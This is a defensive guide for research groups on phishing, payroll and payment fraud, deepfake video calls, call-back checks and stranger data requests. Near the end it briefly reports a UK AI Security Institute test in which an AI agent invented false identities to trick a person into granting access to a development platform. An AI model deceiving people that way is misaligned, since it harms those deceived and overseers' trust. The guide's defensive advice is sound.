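In 2025 a criminal group stole salaries from university staff by getting into their accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2657 and says its emails were about an outbreak of illness on campus, a report of faculty misconduct or a document from the university's president. Some emails linked to Google Docs, which rarely looks suspicious at a university. Some victims' accounts had no second login step, and other victims entered their one-time codes on a sign-in page relayed through the attackers.

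The attackers used the university login to open each victim's profile in Workday, a program for personnel records, and changed the bank account that received the victim's salary. They added a rule to the victim's mailbox that deleted Workday's warning emails. They also registered their own phone numbers as a login method so they could return without the victim's help.

From March 2025, Microsoft saw 11 hijacked accounts at three universities send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities, an average of about 545 addresses per account. The 25 universities may include the three that the emails came from. Microsoft gives no total for the salaries stolen or for the recipients who logged in.

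These emails came from real accounts, so they would have passed all three checks. Microsoft does not report that the attackers posed as the recipients' collaborators or asked for data, but an intruder with the same access could do both. In one organisation, 500 people received the same email and about 10% reported it, close to the rate in the 2021 company trial.

Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes similar thefts from employees in Canada by another group, so this is not one gang's habit.

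The thefts are consistent with the case for passkeys, since the break-ins Microsoft describes involved either no second login step or a code that a fake page could forward. They don't prove that case, because Microsoft does not say whether anyone at those universities used passkeys. Microsoft also sells several of the products it recommends.

### Ways around a passkey

A passkey protects a login only if the account doesn't accept weaker methods. If it still accepts text-message codes, an attacker can use a fake login page to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for a code. Many services keep such fallbacks on by default, so a group that registers passkeys but leaves the codes on may find logging in easier without being much more secure.

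Account recovery can be an even easier way in. Someone claiming to be Duarte could ring the IT desk, say she has lost her phone at a conference in Lisbon, and ask for a new login method before a grant deadline. The conference programme would support the story, and a cloned voice might help. After attacks on British retailers in 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review how their help desks check identity before resetting passwords. Duarte would be less likely to need a reset if she registered a spare security key and kept it at home. The desk could also require a visit or a video call with someone who knows her before resetting a login requested by phone.

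Passkeys that synchronise between devices are only as safe as the Apple, Google or password manager account that copies them, and the university's IT desk usually doesn't control that account. A separate security key avoids this problem and is worth buying for whoever administers the group's data store or code.

Finally, attackers can steal the session after a genuine login. Malware on Duarte's laptop could copy her session token, so the attacker would never have to log in. The false certificate in the Slack attack on open-source developers could also defeat a passkey, because the browser would accept an interceptor's connection as the real site. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen session works. Services can also require the passkey again before a user adds a login method or changes bank details, which would have made the payroll thefts harder even with a stolen session.

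### Labels on outside email

Many universities mark every email from outside with a tag such as "[EXTERNAL]". Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, tested this and other measures by sending simulated phishing emails to 7,044 accounts at a German university hospital. The tags had no effect or an inconsistent one. Hiding the sender's chosen display name did no better, which is disappointing because it removes the easiest way to impersonate Keogh.

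Explicit warnings did much better, as they had in the 2021 company trial. heise's *Study*, a news report on the trial, says that warning banners and spam filters cut risky behaviour by 94% at best, though this depends on a filter detecting the message.

The tags probably fail because people see them constantly. ISACA's *Being Warned* describes an organisation in which about 95% of emails carried a banner. In *Email Banner* (2020), on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list, a university IT worker complained that staff hated the new banner, which filled the preview on their phones, and that many wanted exceptions for outside partners. The requests were reasonable, but each exception makes that partner easier to impersonate. According to Hoxhunt, a security training company, senders can also hide the default banner in Microsoft's email programs, which makes an outside message look internal.

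A label for first-time senders should suit research better. Stanford University's *Email Warning Tags* describes one that appears on messages from people the recipient has not corresponded with before. It would mark mail from someone impersonating Keogh but not from the real Keogh, whom Duarte has written to for two years. She could treat a familiar name with this label as a reason to check.

The main weakness of a first-contact label is that it may disappear once the recipient has replied. If an impostor opens with a harmless question, as TA419 did, the label might appear only on that first message and be gone by the fifth, when the impostor asks for the data. The label would also appear on emails from genuine students and new colleagues, and it would do nothing about a hijacked account. The hospital's results are for general tags, so they don't show whether first-contact labels work.

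Brown University's *How to identify external and suspicious emails in Google Mail* describes a stronger banner that appears when an outside sender's name exactly matches that of someone inside the university. This would catch someone impersonating a head of department, but not someone impersonating Keogh, who works elsewhere. Some commercial filters also accept a list of outside names to watch, and a group could ask its IT desk to add its main collaborators.

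### An order of adoption

1. Register passkeys or security keys, starting with email accounts. Other services send their password resets there, and a hijacked mailbox lets an intruder write to every partner from an address that passes all the checks. Each member should register a spare at the same time. The code repository, data store and computing cluster come next.

2. Switch off text-message codes and other fallbacks, and agree with the IT desk how it will identify a member who has lost everything. This has to follow the spares, or the first lost phone will lock somebody out. Until it is done, a relayed page can still ask for the weaker method.

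3. Enforce DMARC. If the group owns a project domain that never sends email, it can set that to "reject" today. The university's main domain needs months of reports first, so the IT office should start collecting them while members are registering their keys. This comes after the accounts because it mainly protects the people who receive mail in the group's name, and the group itself depends on its partners to do the same.

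4. Ask for first-contact and matching-name warnings in place of a tag on all outside mail. They come last because they rely on a busy person noticing them and the evidence for them is thin. But they are the only measure here that bears on lookalike addresses like those in the Song Wu case.

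## Checking an unusual request before acting on it

A passkey protects Duarte's account, but it can't stop her from sending a file to someone impersonating Keogh. To prevent that, she has to check the request with the real Keogh first. Most methods for checking come from companies' efforts against business email compromise, the type of fraud the impersonator tried on the finance office.

### Payments sent to the wrong account

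Criminals often target a payment that somebody already expects to make, writing in the name of the payee and giving new bank details. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes an elderly buyer in Missouri who was completing a property purchase in March 2025. An email in the name of the title company, which handles the transfer of ownership, told the buyer to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a victim, whom scammers had tricked into sending $1 million on to Hong Kong. A grant instalment would suit this fraud equally well, since outsiders can work out roughly when it is due.

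The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, 16% more than in 2024. Victims reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud cost more. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI. Those complaints involved losses of $30 million, about 1% of the total, but the true share is probably higher because a victim can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote an email.

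An FBI team asks banks to freeze accounts that have received stolen money. In 2025 it froze $679 million, or 58% of the $1.16 billion involved in the 3,900 cases it acted on. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for payments within the United States, which implies about 52% for payments abroad. Most victims of business email compromise should expect a lower rate, because the 3,900 cases include other kinds of fraud, and even if all the frozen money had been theirs, it would cover only 22% of the losses they reported that year.

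Reporting quickly can also help other victims, and the FBI asks victims to file a complaint whatever the amount. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the account that had received the Missouri payment. Because of the earlier report, the receiving bank asked the sending bank whether the instructions were valid. They were not, and the sending bank recalled the money. Nobody can recall a dataset this way, because the attacker keeps a copy, so a group that holds data has to check a request before sharing it.

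### The Hong Kong video meeting

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters. Fortune (2024) reports that he had set aside his initial suspicions after a video call with AI-generated imitations (deepfakes) of the chief financial officer and other staff.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) describes how the attack moved from email to video and then to instant messages. Dezeen reports that the employee doubted the request at first, but the people in the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. Kong reports in *'Everyone looked real'* that the employee was the only real person there. The fraudsters had built the others from publicly available video and audio. They had recorded the meeting in advance, so the fake participants could not respond to him. According to China Daily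 (2024), the fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting and sent further orders by instant message.

The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and learned of the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters. The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). In May, an employee of another multinational in the city lost HK$4 million after a similar meeting with a fake finance chief.

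The Arup employee was right to be suspicious at first, but the evidence that changed his mind came from the attackers. If he had called the real finance chief on a number from the company directory before the first transfer, the company would probably have lost nothing. Calling before any later transfer would have limited the loss.

Ashraf uses the term "decision compression" for how attackers reduce a victim's time and means to check. The fraudsters presented the payments as confidential, and interrupting a live meeting with senior staff to verify their identities would have seemed rude. This is one researcher's interpretation of a single case, based on published accounts, but it explains why someone who already has doubts may still not check.

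### Call-back, step by step

A call-back means confirming a request by contacting the supposed sender through a second channel, one that was known before the request arrived and does not depend on it. Duarte would do this after Wednesday's message asking for the raw data by five o'clock.

1. **Pause.** She sends nothing yet. The deadline is part of the message she is checking, so it can't be a reason to skip the check.

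2. **Find contact details that predate the request.** She uses the number Keogh gave her two years ago, or the list of phone numbers that the partners exchanged at the start of the project. If she has neither, she can ring his university's switchboard, using a number from the university's own website.

3. **Make the contact herself.** She dials the number. If somebody claiming to be Keogh rings her first, she says she will ring back, and then does so on the number she already had.

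4. **Restate the request.** She says what the message asked for, where the file would go and when, and asks whether he wrote it. For new bank details, she asks him to read the account number from his own records, and compares it with the one she received.

5. **Record the answer.** She notes the time, the number she rang, where she found it and what Keogh said. A second person can then see what she checked, and the group can spot repeated requests in the same colleague's name.

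The FBI similarly advises never changing payment details without verifying the change with the intended recipient. The support for call-backs comes from cases like these and from how call-backs work, not from a trial. The FBI's loss figures can't show how many frauds phone calls prevented, because people seldom report money they never lost.

A call-back also establishes only whether Keogh made the request. The real Keogh may ask for something he has no right to have, as in the earlier example of the hospital's four named analysts.

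### Where call-backs go wrong

The most common mistake is to check an unusual request through a channel the attacker controls. Who answers depends on how the attacker is impersonating the supposed sender.

| How Duarte checks | Lookalike address | Forged sender address | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the same thread | The attacker answers | Keogh answers, unless the attacker has set a different reply address | The attacker can answer |
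| Writes a new email to the address she already had | Keogh answers | Keogh answers | The attacker can answer |
| Rings a number given in the message | The attacker answers | The attacker answers | The attacker answers |
| Rings a number she already had | Keogh answers | Keogh answers | Keogh answers |

A new email is better than a reply, and a phone call is better than either. Stanford's *Financial Email Scam Targets Faculty Members* recommends a call or a new email. It describes scammers who use a real faculty member's name on a personal email account and chat about matters such as a health problem before they bring up money. A new message to the colleague's official address would expose these scammers, but not an intruder who has access to that official account. In Ho and colleagues' study, one such intruder reassured people who wrote back to ask.

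Some impostors explain in advance why the usual channel won't work. UCLA's *Impersonation Email Campaigns* reproduces a message from someone posing as a computer science professor, who claimed he could send email from his university account but not receive it. The impostor asked for replies to a Gmail address, along with a résumé and identity documents. UCLA advises anyone who thinks such a message might be real to use the contact details in the university directory. A call to the professor's office could reach him even if the email problem were real.

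Contact details found outside the message can also be false. An intruder in Keogh's account may be able to edit his staff profile or the project's shared contact sheet before writing to Duarte. Each partner can avoid this by saving a copy of the contact sheet when the project starts. The group should confirm any later change to it by calling the old number.

A vague question can produce a false confirmation. If Duarte asks, "Did you email me this morning?", Keogh may say yes because he emailed her a draft. She also shouldn't rely on a third person who says Keogh mentioned the request, since that person may have heard of it only from the attacker.

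Voicemail causes a similar problem. Duarte may leave a message on Keogh's real number and then get a call from an unfamiliar number by someone who sounds like him. The voice is weak evidence, because listeners in the clone experiments usually mistook a copied voice for the real one. She should call Keogh's real number again.

A determined attacker could take over the phone number through a SIM swap, which means getting the phone company to move it to a different phone. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise, so SIM swaps seem to be much rarer. Ashraf predicts that attackers will intercept call-backs more often as more organisations adopt them, for example by answering with a cloned voice. Nobody has tested this prediction. A group can prepare for interception by keeping two ways to reach the people who handle its most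 sensitive material, such as a mobile number and an office line.

### Asking a colleague first

Duarte might also show the message to someone at the next desk. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* compares two hospital experiments that come close to testing whether that would help. In both, a caller told nurses to do something dangerous.

In the first experiment, Charles Hofling's team phoned 22 nurses on night duty in a psychiatric hospital. The caller gave his name as Dr Smith, whom none of the nurses had met. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug that was not on the ward's approved list and whose label gave a maximum dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules barred nurses from giving drugs on a telephone order. The drug was a harmless placebo, and an observer stopped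 each nurse before any patient received it.

Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. Only one questioned who Dr Smith was. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was excessive, and the rest assumed that a doctor's order must be safe. Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other nurses and students, and 31 of them said they would refuse. The two groups differed too much for a strict comparison, as most of the 33 were students and none had a doctor waiting on the line. The gap is still a reason not to rely on researchers' confidence that they would refuse an odd request.

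In 1977 Rank and Jacobson phoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, and only two prepared to give it. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the nurses could consult their colleagues freely, but they also knew the drug, Valium, and the real doctor whose name the caller used.

JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, attributes the lower figure to the chance to discuss the decision. The experiment can't establish that, because nurses who knew Valium could recognise a dangerous dose without asking anybody. They may also have known the doctor well enough to doubt that he would give such an order. With only 18 nurses, the true compliance rate could be as high as about a third, which is still far below Hofling's 95%.

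Later work suggests that having colleagues nearby is not enough. In a simulated emergency run by Delaloye and colleagues in 2020, an actor playing a senior doctor gave the wrong drug order to 48 teams caring for a sick child, and 24 of the teams followed it. Members of those teams tended to challenge one another less, and the actor tended to behave more hierarchically towards them. In a 2022 simulation by Violato and colleagues, 21 of 59 students did not directly challenge a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube.

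A second opinion probably helps when the other person knows something relevant and feels free to object. If a message in Keogh's name worries Duarte, she would do better to ask someone who has worked with him than the nearest student, who may hesitate to question a professor. She should also choose the person herself, because attackers can supply false colleagues, as they did with the Arup employee.

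### Two-person approval

Under a two-person approval rule, two people must separately check and approve an action such as changing a partner's bank details.

A second approval can add no protection if the second person doesn't check the request independently. Suppose, for illustration, that Duarte would spot half of all false requests by reading them, and that a colleague would independently spot half as well. An attacker would get past both of them a quarter of the time. If the colleague approves whatever Duarte has approved, the attacker succeeds half the time, and Duarte may be less careful because she expects her colleague to check.

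Giving the two people different jobs works better because each can catch something the other would miss. Duarte rings Keogh and records his answer. Her colleague reads the record, confirms that the phone number came from the saved list, and checks whether the data agreement allows Keogh to have the file.

Software can enforce the rule in some places. Many code repositories can require a second member to approve a change, and many banks let an organisation require two logins for a payment. This protects a group even when an attacker has taken over one member's account, whereas a call-back by that member does not. Where the rule is only a habit, an impostor can write that the project leader has already approved the request. Ashraf lists references to an organisation's approval process among the details that make a false request convincing. The approver should therefore accept the other approver's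 consent only from that person directly.

The hospital studies are the closest thing to measured evidence on this question, although they cover medical teams following orders rather than two people approving a request. They suggest that a junior researcher is a poor choice to approve a professor's requests. Each approver also needs a deputy, because people will start to make exceptions if the only approver is on a field trip.

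### Code phrases and live challenges

A code phrase is a word or short phrase that collaborators agree on in advance and ask for when they are unsure who is speaking. An attacker who doesn't know the phrase will fail this check even with a perfect clone of a collaborator's voice or face. The case for code phrases is based on this reasoning rather than on trials.

An agreed phrase is most useful when a call-back is impossible. If Keogh has lost his phone at an airport and rings from a borrowed one, Duarte can't reach him on his usual number, but she can ask for the phrase. It fails if an intruder can find it, so the partners should agree it in person or on a call they have already verified, and keep it out of email and shared documents. The person who receives the request should do the asking. Otherwise someone impersonating Keogh could ring Duarte, claim to be suspicious of her, and get her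 to say the phrase first.

A live challenge is a request that the caller do something hard to fake. The Decoder reports that after the Arup fraud, a Hong Kong police inspector suggested asking people on video calls to move their heads or answer questions. Either request would probably have exposed the fraud, because the fraudsters had prerecorded the meeting.

Random challenges defeat simple recordings but are weaker against software that swaps faces during a call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* describes how an attacker can do this with one public photo and a consumer graphics card, feeding the altered video into the call as though it came from a webcam. The false face follows the attacker's own movements, so if Duarte asks him to turn his head, the face on screen turns too.

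*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tests whether gestures expose current face-swapping software. Unusual poses, or objects that partly cover the face, can cause visible errors, but some gestures helped little or not at all. The paper also measures how long a caller's response takes to register. Given one fake and one genuine session, this delay would identify the fake about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the delay comes from the software that makes and transmits the fake, so faster equipment would probably shrink the difference.

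Researchers have designed similar tests for phone calls. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), a system plays the caller an instruction, such as to knock three times while giving their name. It measures how soon the caller starts, then runs further checks on the recording, including whether the voice belongs to the right person. *PITCH* (2024) reports that people who had a machine's help with such challenges correctly classified 79.4% of a balanced set of real and fake recordings.

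The system is wrong about one time in five. If its errors fell equally on real and fake callers, a group relying on it would doubt about 21 of every 100 genuine colleagues and accept about 21 of every 100 impostors. A researcher who asks a caller to wave a hand in front of his face has to judge the result without even that help. A failed challenge is a good reason to end the call, but passing one shouldn't replace a call-back.

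### When the bank checks the name

UK banks run a check called Confirmation of Payee, which researchers have measured, but only roughly. When a customer sets up a payment, the service compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, and warns the customer if they don't match. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) describes it as an important tool against both fraud and mistakes. If the false Keogh gave bank details for an account in a stranger's name, the finance office would see a warning when it typed the name of Keogh's university.

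In August 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check, called Confirmation of Payee. Others joined voluntarily but slowly, and in 2022 the regulator ordered about 400 more firms to introduce it. The regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reports "some evidence" that the check had helped curb the growth of some scams. It had also reduced accidental payments to the wrong account.

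Payment Systems Regulator figures from the first phase suggested that the relevant scams fell at firms that used the check and rose at firms that did not. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the firms had not joined at random. The Payment Systems Regulator (2021) also heard that fraudsters were moving to accounts at firms without the check, so some of the fraud had moved between firms rather than stopped. But customers did abandon some fraudulent payments after a warning, which is a direct benefit.

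Frontier Economics' later *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) can't show what the name check achieved, because it assesses the rules on refunding victims and the publication of banks' fraud records instead.

Fraudsters also learned to tell customers in advance to ignore a "no match" warning, much as the false Keogh might explain that his university's research office banks under another name. The Independent reports that some customers may also have gone ahead because of "click fatigue", or because they did not understand the warning.

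The check has two gaps that matter to universities. In the 2022 consultation, one respondent asked the regulator to include cross-border payments, and another asked it to include bulk payments, where customers were reporting significant fraud. A finance office that sends a grant instalment abroad, or pays dozens of partners from one file, should not assume that anyone has compared the names.

### Which requests to check

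A group that called back about every message would soon stop doing it. With a short list of triggers, members know when a call-back is required, whether or not the message looks suspicious.

- **Release of restricted files.** Someone asks for data or code that an agreement, licence, ethics approval or export rule covers, or for unpublished work that the group has not already agreed to share with that person.
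- **New payment details.** Someone asks the group to change a bank account, payee or method of payment, or to pay a new recipient for the first time.
- **New access rights.** Someone asks for an account on the group's systems, for more permissions, or for a new way of logging in to an existing account.
- **New contact address.** A known colleague starts using an unfamiliar email address, phone number or chat account.

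The last trigger can stop an impostor before he asks for anything valuable. Keir Giles's impersonators and, allegedly, Song wrote from new accounts in colleagues' names. A call about the address would have ended the correspondence before the login page or the request for software. The trigger depends on someone noticing the new address, so it works best with the first-contact warnings described earlier.

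An invented example shows what the triggers save. A group receives 400 unusual requests a year, four of them false. Members who judge the requests by reading them catch half of the false ones and wrongly doubt 10% of the genuine ones. A call-back takes five minutes and always reaches the right person.

| Rule | Call-backs a year | Time | False requests stopped | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
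| Read each request and refuse any that look wrong | 0 | Reading only | 2 of 4 | About 40 |
| Read each request and call back on any that look wrong | About 42 | 3.5 hours | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Call back on every request | 400 | 33 hours | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Call back on the 60 that meet a trigger | 60 | 5 hours | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Reading does badly because false requests are so rare. The members doubt about 42 requests, and 40 of those are genuine:

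396 genuine requests × 10% ≈ 40

4 false requests × 50% = 2

So only about one suspicion in 20 is correct. Members who are wrong that often will probably start to trust their suspicions less. The other two false requests raised no suspicion.

Calling back about every request stops all four, but takes more than four working days. The triggers also stop all four and take only five hours, because they depend on what an attacker would gain from a false request, which is harder to disguise than writing. In a group of 20, each member would make about three calls a year.

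The result depends on all four false requests meeting a trigger. If only three do, the fourth gets through unless somebody doubts it. The group could then call back on every triggered request and on any other that looks wrong. That would take about 94 calls, or just under eight hours, and would stop three false requests for certain and the fourth half the time.

Some attacks would not set off the triggers at first. TA419's invitation to join a committee, for example, did not ask for a restricted file, payment or access. A passkey is the better defence against an attack like that. A harmless question from a stranger also does not set off a trigger, and it should not, since most strangers who ask one are genuine.

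Even among the 60 triggered requests, 56 are genuine, so most of these calls will only confirm what members already believed. People tend to stop following a rule like that. The nurses in Hofling's study were breaking a rule that doctors at their hospital routinely ignored, and they said that doctors became seriously annoyed with nurses who refused a telephone order. A group leader who asks for an exception even once, perhaps because their train is about to enter a tunnel, shows everyone an excuse that an impostor could use.

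### When the sender can't be reached

The five minutes in the example don't include the time spent waiting to reach Keogh. He may be asleep nine time zones away, or actually at the site visit with his phone switched off. Duarte then has to answer the message without knowing who will read her reply.

She should tell the sender that the request is on hold, that the same rule applies to everyone, when she will try to call again, and who else could confirm it. She might write: "I confirm requests like this by phone with everyone. I tried you at 14:20 and will try again at 16:00. I can send the file once we've spoken. If that's too late, I can ring your project manager instead."

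The real Keogh can act on this, because he knows his own phone number and his own project manager. An impostor learns only that he has to get past a phone call. So Duarte should not include the number she rang, mention a code phrase or ask for another number. She also should not accuse the sender, since he is probably genuine.

The impostor might reply with a new number, an angry remark about the deadline, or a call in Keogh's voice. None of these changes what Duarte has to do. If she rings the project manager, she should use a number she already had and ask whether the manager knows of the request from a source other than an email in Keogh's name.

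In the meantime she can send anything that needs no check, such as the published summary table. If the check isn't finished by five o'clock, the funder's panel goes without the raw data that day. This is a real drawback, and a group should decide beforehand to accept it, so that a postdoctoral researcher doesn't have to make the decision alone when the message has a professor's name on it. The group leader should put this in writing and state that it also covers requests made in the leader's own name.

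## Handing over data, code and materials to people who ask

Duarte can call back to find out whether Keogh made a request, but her group still has to decide what it will hand over, to whom and in what form. Scientists expect one another to share, so the group can't simply refuse everyone it doesn't know.

### The norm of open sharing

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described a norm, now called communality, that findings belong to the whole scientific community and scientists should not keep them secret. Many journals have turned part of this norm into a rule by requiring a data availability statement, which tells readers how to get the data behind a paper. Authors often write that their data are "available on reasonable request", and so agree to consider emails from strangers.

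In *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023) write that access to data would ideally not depend on who asks for it. Security advice, by contrast, starts with finding out who is asking. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the norm covers what researchers have found and are free to publish, not a hospital's patient records or a program that somebody else owns. In practice, though, both kinds of material may be in the same folder, and someone could ask for either in an equally friendly email.

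*Beliefs about social dynamics and open science* (2025) reports that researchers also see themselves as sharing to cooperate and serve the public good, and see others as sharing more because of requirements or prestige. An impostor who asks for help appeals to researchers' image of themselves as generous. RSOC's *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage* (2026), advice for Texas universities prompted by the Song Wu case, warns that the openness that helps collaboration can also help attackers.

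### What researchers do when a stranger writes

Several teams have emailed researchers with requests and counted the replies. Some teams posed as invented people, so their experiments resemble pretexting, although they were studying discrimination and openness.

For *What Happens Before* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed 6,548 professors at 259 US universities in 2010. Each email came from an invented student who planned to apply for a doctorate, would be on campus that day or the following Monday, and wanted ten minutes to talk about research. Within a week, 67% of the professors had replied, and nearly all of them offered some help. Most replies came within two days.

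In two studies from the University of Warsaw, researchers asked economists for data or other research material. In the first, Krawczyk and Reuben asked 200 authors for extra material that their papers had promised on request, and 44% sent it. It made little difference whether the email came from Columbia University or from Warsaw. For the second, *Gender, beauty and support networks in academia* (Krawczyk and Smyk, 2015), two real master's students asked 205 authors for raw data.

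Acciai and colleagues posed as four invented people about to start a PhD and wrote to authors in leading journals who had promised data on request. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues took the same approach in the largest experiment, an extension of their 2025 paper *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*. In early 2026, they sent 16,000 data requests from the Gmail accounts of two invented PhD students.

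Other requests came from researchers using their own names. Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck (*Care to share*, 2023) asked social scientists for the code behind their published analyses. Müller, Ficco and colleagues (*A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, 2026) counted the answers to their requests for unreported brain-imaging results. *Data sharing statements* (2025) describes requests to clinical study authors.

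| Study | Request | Number | Replied | Got what they asked for, or a promise of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krawczyk and Smyk | Raw data | 205 | 75% | 35% |
| Krähmer and colleagues | Analysis code | 1,028 | 57% | 37% |
| Acciai and colleagues | Data | 1,634 | 54% | 14% |
| Müller and colleagues | Unreported results or clarifications | 377 | 52% | 29% |
| *Data sharing statements* | Clinical data | 419 | 33% | 10%, and another 12% with conditions |
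| Ibrahim and colleagues | Data | 13,503 delivered | 13% | 13%, including directions to the data |

These rates don't show that researchers have become less willing to share over time, because the methods differed. Krähmer and colleagues sent up to three reminders from a university address. Ibrahim and colleagues sent one email from Gmail and in some cases waited only a week, and recipients never opened nearly half of the emails that arrived. For two decades, studies have documented authors breaking promises to share data, as Hussey (2025) notes in *Data is not available upon request*.

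An honest student who needs a particular dataset often won't get it, but an attacker can improve the odds by asking everyone who has a copy. If five members of a collaboration hold the same file and each independently has a 13% chance of sending it to a stranger, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

Reminders also work. Krähmer and colleagues received 177 sets of code after their first email and 208 after reminders. A person may be embarrassed to write a fourth time, but an AI agent can do it for almost nothing.

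### How little the recipients checked

Most failed requests went unanswered, and researchers who did reply rarely asked who was writing. Ibrahim and colleagues classed 94.5% of the 1,813 replies to their data requests as positive. The other 100 or so include both refusals and questions about the student's credentials, purpose or supervisor, so at most about one reply in 18 contained such a question. Some positive replies only told the student where to apply, and a check may have followed there.

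Clinical researchers were more careful. Of the 137 who replied in *Data sharing statements*, 49 would share only under certain conditions and 26 refused. Both groups most often cited ethical or legal restrictions. This suggests that researchers consider whether a requester is entitled to material when they know that rules cover it.

A mistake by Acciai and colleagues shows how little attention recipients paid to addresses. In the first round of emails, replies to one invented student, Yadan Xing, went to a different address. Only two recipients mentioned the mismatch, and both were still willing to help. Of the four senders in that round, she had the highest response rate. An impostor who sets a different reply address, as the North Korean attackers did, could expect similar results.

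Some recipients did look the sender up. In a second experiment, Krawczyk and Smyk sent 2,775 emails from invented students, each of whom had a website with one photo and a short blog post. The sites received about 44 visitors for every 100 emails, although someone who visited from both home and work could be counted twice. Attractive senders' sites got more visits, so part of the interest was probably curiosity. Visiting a site could not have exposed the deception, because the experimenters had built it. Duarte likewise could not verify a stranger's identity from a page linked in the stranger's own signature.

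The cues that did influence recipients, such as the sender's name and university, are ones an impostor can choose but an honest student can't. Ibrahim and colleagues' English student received replies to 14.7% of his data requests and their South African student to 12.1%. Naming a higher-ranked university or one in England also helped. Among recipients who opened Acciai and colleagues' emails, senders with Chinese names were 7 percentage points less likely to get a reply.

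Personal acquaintance mattered much more. In Müller and colleagues' data, the odds of a reply were about eight times as high when somebody on the team knew the author. If a stranger had a 50% chance of a reply, an acquaintance would have a chance of about 89%. The requests were not random, so acquaintance may not explain the whole difference, but the difference still gives an attacker a good reason to write as Keogh.

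People who agree to help may also send too much. When Krähmer and colleagues asked for analysis code, about one in ten of the packages they received contained 50 files or more, and two contained more than 10,000. A researcher who zips a whole project folder could easily include a password file or another partner's data.

These studies are weaker evidence about restricted material, because the experimenters mostly asked for things that authors had promised or could freely give. A researcher might be more careful with a licensed program. The Song Wu case suggests that some would not be, but nobody has tested this experimentally.

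### What each procedure checks

Universities and laboratories already have procedures that control who can receive data, code and materials. Most were designed to check whether someone is entitled to receive them, and some check the requester's identity poorly or not at all.

| Procedure | Who checks identity | Who checks entitlement | What an impersonator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access committee | The archive and the applicant's institution | The committee | A hijacked institutional account, and an official's approval |
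| Material transfer agreement | The contracts offices of both institutions | The provider's office | A false contact who passes for the other office |
| Export-control review | Often nobody | The export-control office | The name of someone who would pass |
| Repository permissions | Nobody, beyond the account's login | The repository's administrator | An account and a believable request |
| Adding a new collaborator | The member who proposes them | Often nobody | One member's trust |
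| Admission to online meetings | The host | Often nobody | The link and a plausible name |
| Ordering and shipping | The supplier or the sender | The supplier or the sender, and sometimes a regulator | A known customer's name and a delivery address |

A data access committee decides who may use data that are too sensitive to publish, such as genomes. Applicants describe their project, and the committee compares it with what the participants consented to. At dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health's archive of genetic data, applicants must log in to an account and an official at their institution must also approve the request, so a lookalike email address is not enough to get access. A small committee that takes applications by email may study the research plan closely without checking whether the named applicant wrote it. Committees also don't see the requests approved users later receive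 from impostors who pose as colleagues and ask for a copy of the data.

A material transfer agreement is a contract that sets out what the recipient may do with physical material such as cell lines, mice or plasmids. Officials at both institutions sign it, so Duarte can't agree to it alone. This protects her if her contracts office independently looks up the contact details for the other university's office. If it uses the contact on the request form, an attacker can pose as both the scientist and the official. The agreement can take weeks, which tempts colleagues to send material without one.

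In export-control review, a specialist decides whether the law allows someone to receive a technology, program or material. The reviewer asks what the item is, who will receive it, in which country and for what use, then compares the names with government lists of restricted people and organisations. US law can also treat showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Name screening is weak against impersonation because the reviewer checks the name given in the request, which may be false. Song allegedly used the names of US-based researchers, which would probably have raised no objection. RSOC advises universities to have a clear process for identifying controlled software, so that researchers know what needs authorisation before they share it.

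A code repository enforces its permissions strictly, but it grants them to accounts, not people. If an administrator gives access to an account called "mkeogh-lab", whoever opened that account gets the access. Read access usually covers the project's history too, including files deleted years ago. Permissions also can't stop a member with access from emailing a copy.

Adding a new collaborator can give an impostor access to several things at once, such as the mailing list, calendar, shared folder and chat. Fake offers of joint work are common enough that Loughborough University's *Helping protect the University from phishing attacks* lists invitations to collaborate on a paper among the phishing its staff receive. AI agents can make such approaches too. V2 Radio's *UK experts sound alarm after AI caught trying to trick human* (2026) reports that an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security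 Institute created false online identities to persuade a person to give it access to a software development platform. The institute had disabled some safety filters, according to ISPR's *AI agents create fake identities and deceive humans* (2026), but an attacker could do the same.

Before a research group admits a new collaborator, a current member should speak to them, and someone should confirm their appointment with their institution, using contact details from the institution's own website. The group should also list what the newcomer may open and set a date when access ends. For example, a visiting student might get access to one dataset for the summer rather than to the whole shared folder indefinitely.

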